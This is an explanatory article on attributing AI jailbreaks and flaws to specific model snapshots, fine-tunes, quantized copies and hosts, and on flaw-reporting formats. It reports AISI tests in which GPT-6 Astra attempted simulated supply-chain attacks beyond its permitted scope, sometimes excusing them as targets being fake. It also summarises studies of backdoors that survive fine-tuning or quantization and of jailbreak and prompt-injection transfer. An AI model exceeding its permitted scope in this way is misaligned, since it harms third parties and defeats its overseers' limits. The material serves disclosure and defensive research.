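In February, Grok briefly censored certain sources. In May it kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, and xAI again blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. The company's statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, says someone modified the prompt of the "Grok response bot" on X at about 3:15 a.m. PST on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that whoever made the edit bypassed the company's review process.

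xAI's statement is a fairly good affected-version claim. It names the component, the product and the start time, which is more than Microsoft's CVE record for Copilot provides. Even the time needs some care, because California was on daylight time in May. If xAI meant local time, a researcher who converts "PST" literally will be an hour out when searching for the first affected reply.

The behaviour fits xAI's explanation. A new instruction could easily make a chatbot keep returning to one subject until the instruction was removed, whereas a change in training would more likely affect answers on other subjects too. But xAI described the instruction without quoting it, and had an obvious interest in blaming an individual.

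xAI also promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. This lets an outsider attempt the swap. They can put the published prompt in front of a Grok model through xAI's API, ask a fixed set of questions, then add an instruction like the one that xAI described and ask again. If the second set of answers resembles those from May, such an instruction could have caused the incident. It wouldn't prove that it did, since the API model may differ from the one on X. Nor can an outsider confirm that X is running the published prompt, since output tests don't show which component changed.

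Around the same time, Grok questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI hadn't clarified whether the 14 May edit was responsible. The timing alone doesn't show that it was, so the Holocaust answers need a separate entry with the cause marked unknown.

### GPT-6 Astra with its cyber classifiers off

The configuration is most likely to be left out when a technical result becomes a headline. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), published by AISI in September 2026, tested a pre-release version of the model. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. The tests checked whether Astra would attack outside projects when it couldn't solve a security exercise by permitted means.

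In each exercise, the researchers told the model to break into a particular machine and listed the networks it could attack. In the main tests, the model started with a summary of many failed attempts, and internet access seemed to have been left on. Other AI models simulated the results of every action, so no real system was in danger. The researchers switched off Astra's cyber classifiers to measure the model's own behaviour.

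GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, though GPT-5.5 faced fewer scenarios. Some runs ended before the model could try, so Souly and colleagues treat these rates as lower bounds for their test.

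The headline leaves out that the attacks were simulated and that the classifiers were off. Both facts are in the article, but someone who sees only the headline would probably think the public product attacked real software. AISI's own headline included the word "simulations", but the one-line summary on its blog didn't mention the classifiers.

The tests support listing one configuration as affected: pre-release Astra without cyber classifiers, in this kind of exercise. The researchers think the classifiers would probably have blocked much of the behaviour, but they didn't measure how much, so it is unknown how the public product would perform in these tests. The evidence doesn't support either putting the public product in R at a rate of 29.2% or calling it unaffected.

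The headline's phrase "despite being told not to" also needs qualifying. The standard instructions listed the permitted networks, which didn't include the internet, but didn't say that everything else was forbidden. The researchers then added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." On ten scenarios that had often led to misbehaviour in early tests, the most serious attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The headline best fits the runs with the explicit ban, where the rate was about 8% even though the scenarios were chosen to provoke the model.

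That swap also helps explain an earlier incident. In July 2026, during a real AISI exercise with live internet access, GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while trying to get into the simulated network. OpenAI reports that AISI had disabled the cyber classifiers and hadn't explicitly told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet, which AISI identified as a possible contributing cause. The incident alone couldn't show whether the unclear instructions, the missing classifiers or the open connection contributed. The later test supports the explanation that unclear instructions contributed, though it used a different model in a simulation.

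The test's automated reply may also have contributed. Whenever Astra asked for permission, it received the same reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement. On the ten selected scenarios, it asked about a specific action in 82% of runs and treated the reply as permission in 44%. Rerunning the test with a reply that refuses permission would show how much the attacks depended on that wording.

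OpenAI's own tests point the other way on whether Astra is more likely than Sol to exceed its permissions. In one, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard security problems and planted an easier target that they weren't supposed to attack. Both tests in the table used the highest reasoning setting and no cyber safeguards:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attacked the planted target | 55.4% | 0% |
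| AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Replacing Sol with Astra eliminated the misbehaviour in one test and more than quadrupled it in the other. Both results can be right, because the effect of the weights can depend on the situation. Anyone who attributes a flaw to Astra's weights therefore has to specify the behaviour and where the tester saw it.

Some of the difference may come from how the models react to simulations. Astra sometimes justified an attack by saying that its target wasn't real, and it raised such doubts more often than the older models. The doubts weren't always sound, and in one run it called a 64-character string fake because it had miscounted 63 characters. Souly and colleagues can't tell whether this reasoning caused the attacks or only excused them.

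The simulator can change the result. In an earlier version of AISI's test, reported in OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%), and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access. AISI then made the simulation more realistic and changed how it measured the model's doubts, so the later figure of 29.2% doesn't mean that Astra became more dangerous.

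The same problem with headlines recurred in December 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* describes an AISI exercise in which the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run that it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. These results measure capability, which differed greatly between the models. But AISI had again tested them without the public versions' safeguards, a detail that the article mentions but the headline omits.

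OpenAI responded that AISI had used a pre-release version and that the public model had tighter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. This is a reasonable objection to applying the 12 out of 12 result to the public model, but it doesn't give that model's success rate.

According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a misconfigured router in the simulated network let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' security features because it didn't work well with the simulation. To find out how much each condition contributed to the models' success, AISI would have to correct each one separately and run the same models again.

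## Extending the finding to untested versions, fine-tunes and hosts

A tester who traces a jailbreak to one model's weights has still tested only one configuration. Other people may be using last month's snapshot, a compressed copy on a laptop or a rival developer's model, and will want to know whether the finding applies to them. Few testers can check all of these, so they often infer the answer.

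| Inference | What would justify it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| To earlier and later snapshots | tests on both sides of the snapshot, and evidence that the responsible component didn't change between them | any release may include retrained weights or safeguards |
| To fine-tunes, merges, compressed copies and other hosts | proof of which weights the copy came from, and a test of the copy | changing the weights can remove a flaw or create one |
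| To other developers' models | a test of each model, with attacks adapted to it | a prompt can work often on one model and never on another |

### Earlier and later releases

Newer models tend to be safer. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares 72 models and finds a rank correlation of −0.61 between release date and the rate of safety violations. A value of −1 would mean that every newer model had a lower violation rate than every older one. *JailMeter* (2026) reports that 11 jailbreak methods generally succeeded less often on newer Llama and GPT models.

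These averages don't reliably predict the effect of any particular upgrade. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares models from nine product families with their predecessors on the same 40 scenarios. The newer model did worse in four families. The violation rate rose by 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, and chance would not easily explain increases that large. In the health attendant tests, GPT models had become steadily safer, so a family can improve on one behaviour while getting worse on another.

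The same thing can happen within a single release. Franco's tests, described earlier, found a higher overall success rate for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* also breaks the results down by attack and subject. The attack that rewords a request a single time succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. But on requests related to child safety, the success rate of the attack that keeps revising its prompts fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. The newer attacking model in the Fable 5.1 tests could explain some of the rise but is unlikely to explain the fall.

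Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, ran an automated search for jailbreaks on four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models, three times each:

| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |

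All three Gemma 3 runs did worse than any Gemma 2 or Gemma 4 run. Mitra treats the pattern as tentative because three runs per model can't give a p-value below 0.10 and the models also grew from 7 to 31 billion parameters. If the pattern holds, "fixed in Gemma 4" would be roughly right for cybercrime but wrong for misinformation.

Mitra also replayed each generation's prompts on the others. Only 2.4% of the prompts developed on Gemma 3 produced harmful answers from Gemma 4. A new search on Gemma 4 succeeded about five times as often, so replaying old prompts would again have been misleading.

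### Choosing which snapshots to test

Suppose a provider has released 16 snapshots and a tester finds a flaw in the newest. If the flaw appeared once and never went away, the first affected snapshot could be any of the 16. The tester can find it by bisection, testing a snapshot near the middle of the remaining candidates each time. Each test halves the possibilities, so four tests are enough, because 2⁴ = 16.

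Bisection can give a false boundary if the flaw disappears and comes back. The table shows three possible histories:

| Snapshots with the flaw | Tests and results | Range from bisection | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–16 | 8 no, 12 yes, 10 no, 11 yes | 11–16 | none |
| 3–5 and 11–16 | 8 no, 12 yes, 10 no, 11 yes | 11–16 | omits 3–5 |
| 5–8 and 14–16 | 8 yes, 4 no, 6 yes, 5 yes | 5–16 | wrongly includes 9–13 |

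The first two histories give identical test results, so the tester can't notice the omission. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) gives a real example from a study of whether AI-written code is secure as well as functional. With 50 attempts per task, the gap between functionality and security widened in the middle versions of models from Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, then narrowed. Comparing only the first and newest versions would have suggested steady improvement.

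Bisection is reasonable when the tester has good evidence of a single change, such as a changelog showing that the provider added a tool in one release and has kept it since. Without such evidence, the tester needs to check every snapshot. At 100 attempts each, checking all 16 takes 1,600 attempts, or 1,500 if the existing result for the newest snapshot is good enough, compared with 400 for bisection.

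Bisection is also sensitive to mistakes. If each test has a 5% chance of giving the wrong status, the chance of at least one error in four tests is about 19%. An error in the first test is the most serious, because it sends the tester to the wrong half of the list.

A tester who can't afford to check everything can use this compromise:

1. List all 16 snapshots in order, including any that the provider has withdrawn.
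2. Test snapshots 1, 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16. Any run of three or more affected snapshots must include one of these.
3. Wherever two neighbouring results differ, test the snapshots between them.
4. Mark everything else unknown.

For the second history in the table, this plan involves testing 12 snapshots, which is enough to reveal both affected ranges and leaves only snapshots 8, 9, 14 and 15 unknown. It could still miss a flaw that lasted for one or two snapshots.

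### Fine-tunes, merges and compressed copies

Anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune them, quantize them or merge them with another model's weights, and other people can then do the same to the result, so derived models don't form a single sequence.

A jailbreak that works on a model is a good reason to suspect that its fine-tunes are vulnerable too. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, developed jailbreak prompts on several models and tried them on five fine-tunes of each. Prompts developed on a fine-tune's parent worked better on it than prompts developed on unrelated models.

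A fine-tune may not inherit all of its parent's jailbreaks. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced the transfer by rearranging the parent's weights before fine-tuning, without changing its outputs. This makes jailbreaks that worked on the parent less useful, but new attacks on the fine-tune might still work. A fine-tune can also have flaws that its parent lacks. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites a study of harmless training data in which examples containing lists or mathematical formats tended to weaken safety the most.

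Backdoors can survive fine-tuning too. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor that made a model reveal its system prompt, then fine-tuned the model on an unrelated classification task. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on the new task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a fine-tuned clean model, so an ordinary quality check would have missed the backdoor.

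A clean result for the parent doesn't clear its copies either. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes a backdoor designed to stay dormant until someone merges the model. The researchers also tried two other changes on a version of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Version | Attack success without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Parent with the dormant backdoor | 0% | 0% |
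| After light fine-tuning | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| 8-bit copy | 72.50% | 91.67% |

The 8-bit copy usually failed even without the trigger, so much of the damage was a general loss of safety. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) found that some other backdoors were more selective, working with one quantization method and hardly at all with another, though it tested only models with about a billion parameters.

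Quantization can change how often a model refuses even without a backdoor, and not always for the worse. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts, while its standard 4-bit copy complied with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks.

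In a different test, which began each reply with a compliant opening, the share of harmful replies rose from 18.0% for Qwen2.5-3B to 24.2% for its 4-bit copy. Copies in another 4-bit format, llama.cpp's Q4_K_M, showed no clear change for either model. A claim that a flaw affects "the 4-bit copy" therefore needs to identify the exact build.

Comparing a model and its copy on one prompt is not enough. Kaya found that 8-bit copies had about the same overall rate of harmful replies as the originals, but the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of individual prompts. A jailbreak that works on the original and fails on the copy may be in that group by chance.

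Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, found that a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B complied with 19.0% of unsafe requests, compared with 14.7% for the original. For deceptive requests, the rates were 53.7% and 42.7%. With 300 requests in each test, the first difference could easily be due to chance, but the second probably isn't. Kaya found no significant change in a 4-bit Qwen3-4B, but used a different release of the model and different quantization software.

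A damaged copy can also look more compliant than it is. When Agnihotri and colleagues reduced the smaller Qwen3-1.7B to 4-bit precision, its measured compliance with unsafe requests rose from 56.7% to 77.6%. But a check for repeated text flagged 42% of the copy's answers as incoherent, up from 3%, so the judge may have counted some incoherent answers as compliance.

The same applies to hosts, since some serve altered weights under the original name. Knowing whether the parent model has the flaw can help a tester decide which copies to test first, but each copy still needs to be tested.

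### Finding out what a model was made from

A tester needs to know which models descend from which to find the copies that might share a flaw. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, had about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. Uploaders can name the base model in a field on the site, but *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) points out that the field is optional and that nobody verifies it. The paper cites research by Horwitz and colleagues, who found that more than 60% of models on the site had no documented parent.

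When a model's base-model field is blank, its parent can sometimes be identified from its description. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested a simple program that searches the description for other models' names, with the base-model field removed. The names it found included the correct parent for 54.3% of 2,055 derived models. The test could include only models whose parents were already known, so the program may do worse on poorly documented ones.

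Missing metadata can also hide a model's ancestors. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) used predictions to fill in missing information about how each model was made. Some lineages then turned out to begin with an earlier merge or fine-tune that the original records had left out. Someone tracing a flaw through the original records could stop at a later model without testing its parent.

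With open weights, a tester can check a model's ancestry directly. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples weights from the same positions in two models and measures their similarity, where 1 means the two samples point in exactly the same direction. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

The tool can also estimate what went into a merge. Most merging methods produce something close to a weighted average, so if y is the sample from the merged model and xᵢ is the sample from parent i, then

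y ≈ Σ αᵢxᵢ, with Σ αᵢ = 1

The tool finds the best-fitting weights αᵢ. For one merge with a published recipe, its estimates were within 0.011 of the true values. A tester could use the estimates to decide which parent models to examine for the flaw.

In a test on 15 models, the tool correctly identified all 13 parents and made no false matches, but the test was small and run by the tool's developers. The tool can return "unresolved" when two possible parents are too similar to tell apart. It can't detect distillation, because a model trained on another model's answers doesn't copy that model's weights.

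### Other developers' models

Much of the current concern about jailbreaks that work across models goes back to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Zou and colleagues used an automated search on open-weight models to find strings of text that made the models comply with harmful requests, then tried the same strings on commercial models. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites studies where prompts developed on open models also worked on closed ones, and notes that attackers can use small models to prepare prompts for large ones.

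Longpre and Appel argue in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that flaws often transfer to similar systems, yet many researchers report a flaw to only one developer or to none. They want reports to reach every developer that might be affected. Later results support the concern but show that transfer depends heavily on which model the attack came from.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which people planted instructions to hijack AI agents. The organisers then tried the successful attacks on other models:

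| Attacks that had worked on | Tried on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | all other models | 44–81% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | more vulnerable models | 25–64% |

Only 44 attacks had worked on Opus 4.5, so the first row covers a small and unusually strong group. Other studies found the same asymmetry. In the competition covered by *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), attacks discovered on OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet transferred especially well. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks developed on Llama 3.2 worked better on the less resistant Qwen 2.5 than Qwen attacks worked on Llama. A flaw in a model that is hard to attack is therefore a stronger reason to alert other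 developers than a flaw in one that is easy to attack.

Transfer rates also depend on which attacks researchers count. Between Gemma generations, Mitra found rates of only 1.4% to 7.9%, far below most of the rates in the competition. But Mitra's figures include prompts that had failed on the original model, while the competition's include only attacks that had succeeded. Prompts developed on Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7% of the time on Gemma 3 and 2.4% of the time on Gemma 4. Even counting only the prompts that succeeded on Gemma 3, at most about one in 14 could have carried over, which is still a low rate.

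The definition of success matters even more. The transfer rate into Gemma 3 was 44% to 46% when Mitra counted every answer that wasn't a refusal, but only 4.5% to 6.7% when the answer also had to be harmful. The first version of Mitra's paper used the looser definition.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for ways to predict when jailbreaks transfer between models. They tried 10,329 jailbreak prompts on each of 20 open-weight models, giving 380 source-target pairs. They defined a prompt's strength as the average harmfulness score of ten answers to it.

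They also measured how similarly two models represent ordinary text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 others that a model represents most similarly. If G and G′ are the resulting sets of pairs for two models, the similarity is

|G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

If the two models agree on 50 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, the similarity is 50/150, or about 0.33.

Angell and colleagues found that stronger jailbreaks were more likely to transfer, especially between similar models. No pair of highly similar models had weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. They measured transfer by how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another, not by the share of prompts that worked on both, so measured transfer can be strong even if very few prompts work on the second model.

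Training a model to imitate another's harmless answers made the two more similar and increased transfer between them. Models from different developers can therefore share weaknesses even if comparing their weights shows no connection.

Whether an attack transfers also depends on the request. Ball and colleagues found that attacks transferred more easily when the request weakly activated a model's internal signal for refusal, and when the text added by the attack strongly suppressed that signal. Similarity in meaning between two requests predicted transfer poorly. Some attacks failed on the request they were developed for but worked on others, so testers should try several requests before deciding that an attack doesn't transfer.

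### "All large language models" and "fixed in the new version"

Overstated claims often begin with a short run of successes. Suppose a jailbreak works on all five models that someone tests. If those models were a random sample, the lowest share of affected models consistent with the result at the 95% level would be q, where

q⁵ = 0.05

This gives q ≈ 55%, well short of "all large language models". Testers also tend to choose popular models, several of which may be related. Even the 20 models in Angell's study came from only three families. The claim may also come from confusing vulnerability to some jailbreak, which almost every model probably has, with vulnerability to a particular one.

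A claim that a flaw is "fixed in the new version" can be wrong if the tester only replayed old prompts, or if the improvement covers only some subjects. The claim also doesn't apply to older snapshots that customers still use, or to fine-tunes and compressed copies of the old weights. Assuming those are unaffected understates how far the flaw extends.

An "unknown" status prevents both errors, because the tester doesn't have to guess. It also keeps an untested configuration separate from one with a measured rate of zero. Franco's results do this by marking the attacks that nobody ran on Fable 5.1 as "not run". An affected-version claim for an invented flaw, with the threshold at 5%, might look like this:

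| Configuration | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot 16 on the developer's API | 12 successes in 100 attempts | affected |
| Snapshot 10 on the developer's API | 0 in 100, using attacks developed for it | unaffected |
| Snapshot 9 | provider withdrew it before testing | unknown |
| 4-bit copy of snapshot 16 | parent affected, copy not tested | unknown |
| Fine-tune with no recorded parent | not tested | unknown |
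| Another developer's model | 0 in 100, using only the original prompts | unknown |

Each "unknown" should come with a reason, because the reason determines what to do next. Anyone with the 4-bit copy can test it immediately, but snapshot 9 may stay unknown unless the provider kept the weights and is willing to run the test.

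## Writing the attribution into a report and keeping it current

A list of statuses is only useful once it reaches the developer, the companies that run the model and whoever tests it next. Most forms for reporting AI flaws have no good place for one. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that most collect only the model's name or leave further detail to an open text box.

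### What the forms collect

Developers told the researchers that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the access channel and the user's location, because location determines which laws apply.

| Reporting system | Systems covered | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Anthropic's | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google's AI bug bounty | Google's | 8–9 | 10–12 |
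| OpenAI's content reports | OpenAI's | 6–9 | 12–15 |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | OpenAI's | 4 | 7 |
| CERT Coordination Center | any | 13 | 23–29 |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | any | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI | any | 15 | 53 |
| AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database | any | 6 | 13–19 |
| 0DIN, Mozilla's AI bug bounty | any | 9 | 10 |
| AI Incident Database | any | 7 | 19 |
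| AIAAIC, a public list of AI incidents | any | 9 | 10 |
| OECD's reporting framework | any | 7 | 29 |

A long form can still leave the version vague. In the survey, a form counted as identifying the affected system if it had a field for an answer such as "GPT-4 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet". "GPT-4" covers several snapshots, so a developer could receive a form that met this standard and still not know which snapshot to examine.

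Recipients also want to know whether a flaw is already public, because that affects how quickly they need to act. Only the CERT and Google forms cover this, though the researchers consulted the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, and some may have changed since. They also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

### FLARE-AI, AVID and the 2025 proposal

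After the survey, Longpre and colleagues built a reporting tool, also called FLARE-AI, with advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations. It first establishes whether harm has already occurred, whether someone could exploit the flaw maliciously and whether the flaw involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the tool doesn't accept the report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. Otherwise it shows only the fields relevant to that kind of flaw, up to 30 in all.

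A FLARE-AI report must include the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact, a timestamp and an identifier for the reporter. Only the system and the timestamp help with attribution. The reporter's location, steps to reproduce the flaw and statistical results are optional, so a valid report can still be as vague as the ones FLARE-AI is meant to replace.

The tool produces a file in JSON-LD, a version of JSON that labels what each item refers to, so a program can find the affected system and suggest who should receive the report. The paper's sample file, however, gives the system as "OpenAI (ChatGPT, API, Playground)" and the version as "GPT-3.5-Turbo", which puts three access routes in one entry and a model name in the version field. A program that relied on these fields would file the flaw under the wrong model, because the attack described in the file was on two other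 OpenAI models, ada and babbage.

FLARE-AI grew out of a 2025 proposal by many of the same researchers. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes the proposal's three parts: a standard report template modelled on software security reports, legal protection for good-faith testers, and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would track known flaws and what developers do about them. FLARE-AI turns the template into a working form, but it doesn't store reports centrally, so it can't provide the tracking proposed for the centre.

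Each public AVID record names the developer, the deployer, and the affected dataset, model or system, according to AVID's *auxiliary classes*. Naming the developer and deployer separately is useful because a host may serve altered weights. But the format as described there has no field for a model version, an access route or a system prompt.

In a March 2026 record, AVID (2026) lists the model rnj-1-instruct, made by Essential AI and hosted by Together AI, without a file hash or a dated identifier. The record's "Version" line reads 0.3.2, which seems to be AVID's own numbering, though a reader could easily take it for the model's. The record does give counts, which many jailbreak reports lack. One automatic detector counted all 127 attempts as failures of the model and another counted 82, so the attack success rate is 100% or 65% depending on the detector.

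AVID also grades reports by the strength of their evidence. AVID's *Base Classes* says an "issue" rests on one or a few examples, while a "measurement" is quantitative. AVID's *Database* uses "report" for one documented occurrence and "vulnerability" for a failure that recurs. In *What's New in AVID*, Majumdar announced 277 new reports but no new vulnerabilities, because people in the field don't yet agree on what an AI vulnerability is.

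### How much to ask of the reporter

Every extra field on a report form makes it more likely that someone will give up and post the jailbreak on social media instead. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of form-filling. Security researchers consulted about FLARE-AI wanted a short form with an "unknown" option, while developers wanted more detail. Academics doubted that people reporting a flaw in a closed system could tell whether training data or a system prompt had caused it.

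Much of this conflict disappears if the reporter doesn't have to type the details. A tester using an API can attach the saved requests, which already contain the model identifier, time and settings. Someone using a chat site can link to the conversation, and the provider may be able to look up which model and safeguards handled it. Several developers asked for this kind of link.

Only the developer can use a report that gives just the product, access route, time and conversation. Other companies and testers won't know which version had the flaw unless the developer adds the snapshot and configuration to the public record. It seems reasonable to require only those four details from a casual user, and to expect a full record from anyone who publishes a success rate or claims that a whole version is affected.

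### A complete record and a vague one

Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak in examplemodel, an invented model from an invented company, ExampleCo. The table shows a complete record of the finding beside the kind of report people often publish instead.

| Item | Complete record | Vague report |
|---|---|---|
| System | two snapshots of examplemodel on ExampleCo's API, and its chat app | "ExampleCo's latest model" |
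| Flaw | writes a phishing email aimed at a named person, which ExampleCo's policy prohibits | "helps scammers" |
| Dates | 3–5 September 2026, with UTC times in the attached log | "recently" |
| Account and location | paid API account and free app account, both in the UK | not given |
| Settings | temperature 1.0 on the API, no tools, no system prompt unless stated; app settings unknown | not given |
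| Attempts | 100 different requests, each tried once per test | "it kept working" |
| Prompts | a separate set developed for each snapshot with equal effort; sent to ExampleCo, with a hash published | "a simple trick" |
| Scoring rule | success means an email that is ready to send; two people read every answer | not given |
| Threshold | 5%, chosen before testing | not given |
| Component evidence | safety instructions in the system prompt cut successes from 24 to 5; weights and classifier not tested separately | "the safety training is broken" |
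| Disclosure | reported to ExampleCo on 7 September, not yet public | posted on social media |

The hash lets later testers confirm that they have received the same prompts without the tester having to publish them. The complete record also gives a result and status for each configuration:

| Configuration | Successes | 95% interval | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| August snapshot, API | 24 of 100 | 16.7–33.2% | affected |
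| August snapshot, API, with added safety instructions | 5 of 100 | 2.2–11.2% | unknown, too few attempts |
| Chat app, snapshot not shown | 2 of 100 | 0.6–7.0% | unknown, too few attempts |
| May snapshot, API | 0 of 100 with each set of prompts | 0–3.7% | not affected |
| February snapshot | not tested | – | unknown, withdrawn in August |

ExampleCo can't use the vague report to find the conversations in its logs or tell which snapshot to examine. Its staff might test the chat app 20 times, see no successes and close the case. If the true success rate in the app is 2%, 20 tests would produce no successes about two times in three.

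A company still using the May snapshot could end up worse off if it reads that examplemodel is unsafe, assumes a newer release must be better, and moves to the August snapshot, where the jailbreak works about a quarter of the time. A company already on the August snapshot doesn't learn that adding safety instructions would greatly reduce the risk while it waits for a fix.

A second tester who fails to reproduce the result in the vague report learns little from the failure. A regulator can't use the report to establish what people in the UK could get from the app on 4 September.

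### Who may change a status

The complete record will go out of date too. The original tester has the evidence but may lose interest or access, and the developer knows what changed but benefits from a status of "fixed". One workable rule is to let both of them, and any later testers, add dated entries with their evidence but not overwrite anyone else's. Whoever maintains the record then sets the current status and cites the entry that supports it.

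This requires someone to maintain the record. With FLARE-AI, each recipient has a separate copy, so a correction sent to one may never reach the others. The design includes a way to pass on status updates, but the tool Zhu and colleagues released on 1 July 2026 was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. A coordination centre like the one in the 2025 proposal would be a better place to keep a status that has to change.

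### Fix claims and retests

A developer that says it has fixed a flaw should publish enough for someone else to check:

- the component it changed, and the identifier of the corrected configuration
- when the change was complete on each access route and in each region
- attempts and successes before and after, the scoring rule, and whether the testers developed new attacks
- which older snapshots, downloadable copies and other configurations remain affected

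Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 repair includes much of this information. It identifies a new classifier and gives a date and a blocking rate. Customers need the date to tell which past conversations to review. A company that runs the same weights behind a different classifier needs to know which component changed to tell whether the repair covers its deployment.

Suppose ExampleCo releases a new snapshot on 18 September and announces that it fixes the phishing jailbreak. The tester can check in four steps:

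1. Run the original prompts on the August snapshot again. They succeed 22 times in 100, close to the first result.
2. Run them on the September snapshot with the same settings and scoring rule. They succeed once.
3. Develop new attacks on the September snapshot with as much effort as before. They succeed 12 times in 100.
4. Add the results to the record. The September snapshot is affected, because the interval for 12 in 100 starts at 7.0%.

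ExampleCo's announcement was right about the original prompts but wrong about the flaw. The first step can change the explanation. If the August snapshot had also dropped to one success, the likely cause would be a change to something both snapshots share, such as the classifier. The August snapshot's status would then need a date, "affected until 18 September", even though its name and weights stayed the same. The tester would also need to try new attacks on it before calling it fixed.

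### Withdrawn snapshots and separate access routes

When a provider withdraws a snapshot, the maintainer should keep its entry and add the withdrawal date. "Withdrawn" means that people can no longer use the snapshot, not that the flaw is fixed. The entry is still useful because customers may need to review the snapshot's past outputs, and fine-tunes of it may still be in service. Testers who get notice of a withdrawal should run any missing tests before the snapshot becomes unavailable and save the outputs.

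A model can also be withdrawn from one route and remain available on another. OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT in October 2026 but keep it in the API. After that, a single status for the model would mislead some readers. "Withdrawn" would suggest to API customers that they had nothing to check, while "affected" would suggest that ChatGPT users could still select it.

| Route | Available after the removal | A jailbreak found in September |
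|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT | no | keep the last status, with the removal date |
| GPT-5.5 in the API | yes | status depends on tests of the API |

Removing GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT doesn't repair the model, so the API status shouldn't change. Testing the API also can't settle an old question about ChatGPT, because the two are different configurations. The model that replaced GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT needs its own entry, with its status initially set to unknown.

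### VEX statements

Software suppliers already publish statuses that change over time, in a format called Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX). In a VEX statement, the supplier names a product and a vulnerability and states whether the vulnerability affects the product. This is useful when a program contains a faulty library but never runs the faulty part. A scanner would flag the program because the library is present, and the supplier can use a VEX statement to tell customers that they don't need to act.

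| VEX status | Meaning for software | Evidence needed for a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| not affected | customers don't need to act | a rate below the threshold, using attacks developed for that configuration |
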